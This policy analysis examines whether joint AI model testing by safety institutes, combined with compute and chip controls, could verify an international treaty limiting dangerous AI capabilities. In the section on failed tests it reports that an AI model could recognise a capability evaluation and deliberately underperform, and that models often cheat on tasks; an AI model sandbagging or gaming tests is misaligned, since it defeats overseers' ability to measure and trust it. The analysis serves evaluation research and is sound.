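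The guidance does not specify how much effort evaluators should put into their prompts. It allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test, so the three scores on the reading test could all still be acceptable. To limit excessive tuning, it suggests as a starting point that evaluators adjust their prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and report only the score on the rest. That works well with thousands of questions, but on a test the size of Cybench it would leave only eight to 12 tasks, and a single success would move the score by 8 to 13 percentage points.

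The guidance does not cover agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, although the Network plans to work on agents next. A treaty on hacking ability would depend on agent tests, and its parties would have to agree on what the scores mean.

The US institute missed the third exercise but has strongly influenced these documents. The July guidance builds on its draft advice on automated tests. The US institute participates to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It also intends to keep advocating for US interests in the Network. A neutral inspectorate would not have these aims, though they are compatible with accurate measurement.

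The Canadian institute has since argued that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. Publishing these questions could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the answers. But a second institute cannot repeat a test without the questions, so governments would have to share their most sensitive tests with each other privately.

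## Could shared testing verify a treaty?

The Network's joint exercises mostly concern whether test results can be repeated. A treaty would also depend on which models inspectors can see, how well their tests reveal a model's abilities, where the parties set the limit, and whether rival states let inspectors in.

### The case for testing capability

A treaty on dangerous AI is about what models can do. A government that fears AI-run cyberattacks cares whether a rival's model can break into its networks, no matter how the rival trained it. The institutes already employ people who test for such abilities, several institutes share testing software, and some have early access to new models. A treaty inspectorate could build on this.

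The main alternative is to limit training compute, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic). When Anthropic backed California's AI law SB 53, it called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, so a rule based on 10²⁶ alone would miss capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, which reported these remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

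That is roughly where the most powerful models stood two years earlier, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A lower threshold is also harder to police. If an AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a state would need about 30,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in 96 days, but only 3,000 to reach 10²⁵ in the same time.

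Some supporters of compute limits found the disclosure worrying. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), written by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for most proposed treaties, because small, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the treaties' designers assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models and that the largest may have used more. Nesov considers the important figure to be the compute required for the most dangerous abilities. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and better methods cut that to a third, a state would still need 10²⁶ to match it. On this view, compute limits still work, but the parties would have to keep lowering them as algorithms improve, which a limit on capability would not require.

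### Models that inspectors never see

A test covers only the model the tester is given. In early December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An inspector who tested only Fable 5.2 would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's best model was, and outsiders know about the gap because the company chose to reveal it.

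Supporters of verification reply that a secret model still needs chips, electricity and people. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. A government could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Each has a countermeasure. A state could put a data centre underground and release its heat into a lake, buy chips through shell companies, or use older chips.

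Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory. Alternatively, inspectors could start from each state's declared stock. Cameras and repeat visits would then show whether chips had left the declared data centres. This method requires physical access but no new technology.

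Inspectors inside the companies could also find undeclared models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators would be more likely than visiting testers to learn of an internal model. But Anthropic is inviting them, and a state hiding a military project would be very unlikely to do the same.

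Inspectors may not receive the same model that the developer declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the tested weights (the trained parameters) match those the developer trained or uses. A digital fingerprint could do this, since changing the weights changes the fingerprint. Further training after the inspection would also change the weights, so inspectors would have to test the model again.

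### What a failed test proves

No known method shows when testers have reached a model's full ability, so Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw in an early test. With a different agent design, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

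In 2026, the UK institute found that scores rise with the amount of compute an agent may use, which also suggests that a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. A treaty needs an upper bound more than a lower one, because each side wants to know that the other's models cannot do what the treaty forbids.

Barnett and Thiergart warn of another problem, that an AI system could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly. Under a treaty, the state that owns the model would also have a reason to train it to fail. Inspectors might bring out a hidden skill by training the model further on good examples of it, but they cannot supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

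Cheating can distort results in the other direction, because a model that finds the answer without doing the task looks more capable than it is. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often models cheat, which researchers built because the problem is so common. Inspectors would have to check the records of successful attempts for cheating before alleging a violation.

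The best reply to the problem of upper bounds is that, if the treaty concerns misuse by people, inspectors only have to bring out more of the model's abilities than the people who might misuse it could. They do not have to find everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Inspectors could have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as permission to train the model further or access to a version without safety training. That may be enough against criminals, but it is much less convincing against a government, which can assign its own experts to the model for years after a short inspection.

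The parties could instead write the test conditions into the limit, for example by banning any model that completes an agreed attack within 100 million tokens per attempt. Inspectors could check that rule without knowing the model's full ability. But a state could lawfully own a model that needs 200 million tokens to complete the attack, so the token budget would have to be close to the number of tokens a serious attacker would use.

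### A cap of 40%

Suppose a treaty banned any model able to solve more than 40% of hacking tasks like those in the US institute's 2024 suite. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of the suite's 40 tasks, or 45%, but the margin of error is wide enough that its true rate could be below the limit.

The standard error of o1's score is √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so o1's success rate on all tasks of this kind could plausibly be from about 29% to 61%. The test therefore shows neither a breach nor compliance.

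By the same method, a model would have to solve at least 23 of the 40 tasks to show a breach, and no more than 10 to show compliance. Both models the institutes tested in 2024 fell in between.

The institute would need about 380 similar tasks to narrow the range to 5 points in each direction (0.45 × 0.55 × (1.96 ÷ 0.05)²). Even then, a score of 45% would give a range of 40% to 50%, which only just reaches the limit. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that every inspector uses the same agent design.

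The parties could avoid sampling error by defining the limit as a score on those particular 40 tasks, but a state could then train its model to fail them while keeping its general hacking ability. It might be better to treat an unclear score as grounds for more testing. If a model solved 11 to 22 tasks, the inspectors would return with a longer test, and neither government would have to accuse the other because of two or three tasks.

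The parties would also have to update the test. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that models' skills at AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Each new version of a treaty test would reopen the negotiation over where the limit belongs.

Other limits have similar problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that pretraining loss does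 not depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. Because they expect companies to relabel projects to escape the rule, they define the restricted work broadly and accept that the definition will cover some harmless work.

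### Letting a rival inspect

A treaty could turn the institutes' voluntary access into an obligation, but the parties would still have to let foreigners examine technology they regard as vital to their security.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how sensitive disclosure is, even between willing partners. Anthropic gave METR internal access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which ones relied on the missing evidence.

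Treaty inspectors could work in a similar way, seeing the secrets but reporting only whether the state had complied. But METR does not work for a competitor. If a Chinese official inspected Anthropic, or an American one inspected Moonshot, the inspector's own government would be the party most interested in the company's secrets. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American, nearly agreed in 2026 to test each other's public models but did not complete the deal.

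Trusted execution environments might reduce the need for trust. These are protected parts of a chip that run only approved programs and hide the data inside from everyone else. The developer could load its model, the inspectors could load their secret test, and both would see only the score. Some Nvidia chips already support a version of this. Scher and Thiergart think that simple forms could be ready soon but that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Inspectors would also be unable to check for faulty tasks or cheating by reading the model's attempts at the test.

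Arms control offers encouraging precedents. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit a suspicious site at short notice. Wasil and colleagues see New START's limited, highly structured visits as a useful template for inspecting data centres. These precedents fit the testing of AI models less well, because someone with full access to a model's weights could copy the model, whereas an inspector who counts the warheads on a missile learns little about how to build them.

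### Talks between the United States and China

In February 2025 Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The association has not joined the Network, so any joint testing by the United States and China would need a separate agreement.

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, met on 20 September and agreed to continue the talks. They also proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News,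 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

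Model testing would contribute little to either the incident channel or the military understanding. An incident channel carries a warning once something has gone wrong, and it gives neither side access to the other's models. The military understanding is about how armed forces use AI, and a model's score on a hacking test cannot show whether an officer approved a strike.

The talks also let each side learn about the other. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials say the talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That insight is a reason for Washington to keep talking, but it also gives Beijing grounds to be wary of inspectors.

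### What evaluation and compute controls can each detect

Compute controls are rules on AI chips and data centres, together with the monitoring used to enforce them. The table compares what inspectors could detect with each method, assuming the state has let them in.

| Possible violation | Evaluation | Compute controls |
|---|---|---|
| A declared model exceeds a capability limit | Yes, if the test brings out the ability | No, they show only how much compute went into it |
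| A state secretly trains a large model | No | Yes, if inspectors have tracked the chips |
| A state trains a dangerous model with little compute | Yes, if inspectors receive the model | Probably not |
| A state submits a weaker model in place of the real one | Not reliably | Partly, if records link the tested model to its training |
| Better tools make an existing model more dangerous | Yes, if inspectors test it again | Probably not |

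Each method covers some of the other's gaps, but neither would reliably detect a dangerous model that a state trained in secret with little compute. That gap will grow if algorithms keep improving.

Researchers on verification differ in how much weight they give evaluation. Wasil and colleagues concentrate on data centres and training runs, and leave the checking of required evaluations to future work. Scher and Thiergart make authentic evaluations one of their three main goals, but doubt that evaluation science is mature enough to establish many important properties of a model, even if the security problems are solved. Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations are useful but should not be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for combining the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which treats evaluation as one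 of four tasks that inspectors must complete.

### How a combined scheme could work

Suppose two states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model unless the finished model stays below an agreed limit on hacking. A scheme like the one Baker and colleagues propose could have five steps.

1. Each state declares its AI chips and data centres. Inspectors count the chips and compare the total with factory and customs records, while intelligence agencies look for hidden sites.

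2. Each data centre keeps a record of what its chips do, and inspectors check whether the record accounts for all the available time. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million, 300,000 remain unexplained. At 400 trillion operations a second, those hours would provide about 4 × 10²³ operations, so the centre would need 23 such months to train a forbidden model in secret.

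3. Inspectors confirm that each declared model came from the training on record. They could repeat small parts of the work on computers that both states trust, then take a fingerprint of the finished weights.

4. Inspectors run the agreed hacking tests on the model with that fingerprint. An unclear score leads to a longer test.

5. Inspectors interview staff and protect whistleblowers, who might reveal a hidden data centre or a model trained to fail. They also test a model again when its developer changes it.

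The arithmetic in the second step has a weakness, because 23 data centres that each had the same unexplained time could together reach 10²⁵ operations in one month. Scher and Thiergart expect training spread over many sites to become easier, and suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections inside it and a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but would be of little use in a large shared training run.

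Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The six are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

The AI safety institutes' experience is most useful in the fourth step. Their current tests do not cover the first three, which require access to chips and training records. Baker and colleagues suggest that institutes could also fund research on the missing technology and take part in pilot projects. For instance, two friendly institutes could try a sealed test on a model they both already have and compare the result with that of an ordinary test.

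Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, although interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the methods they examined need years of development, but they still consider many agreements verifiable at short notice, because inspectors with enough physical access to data centres could often do without the missing technology.
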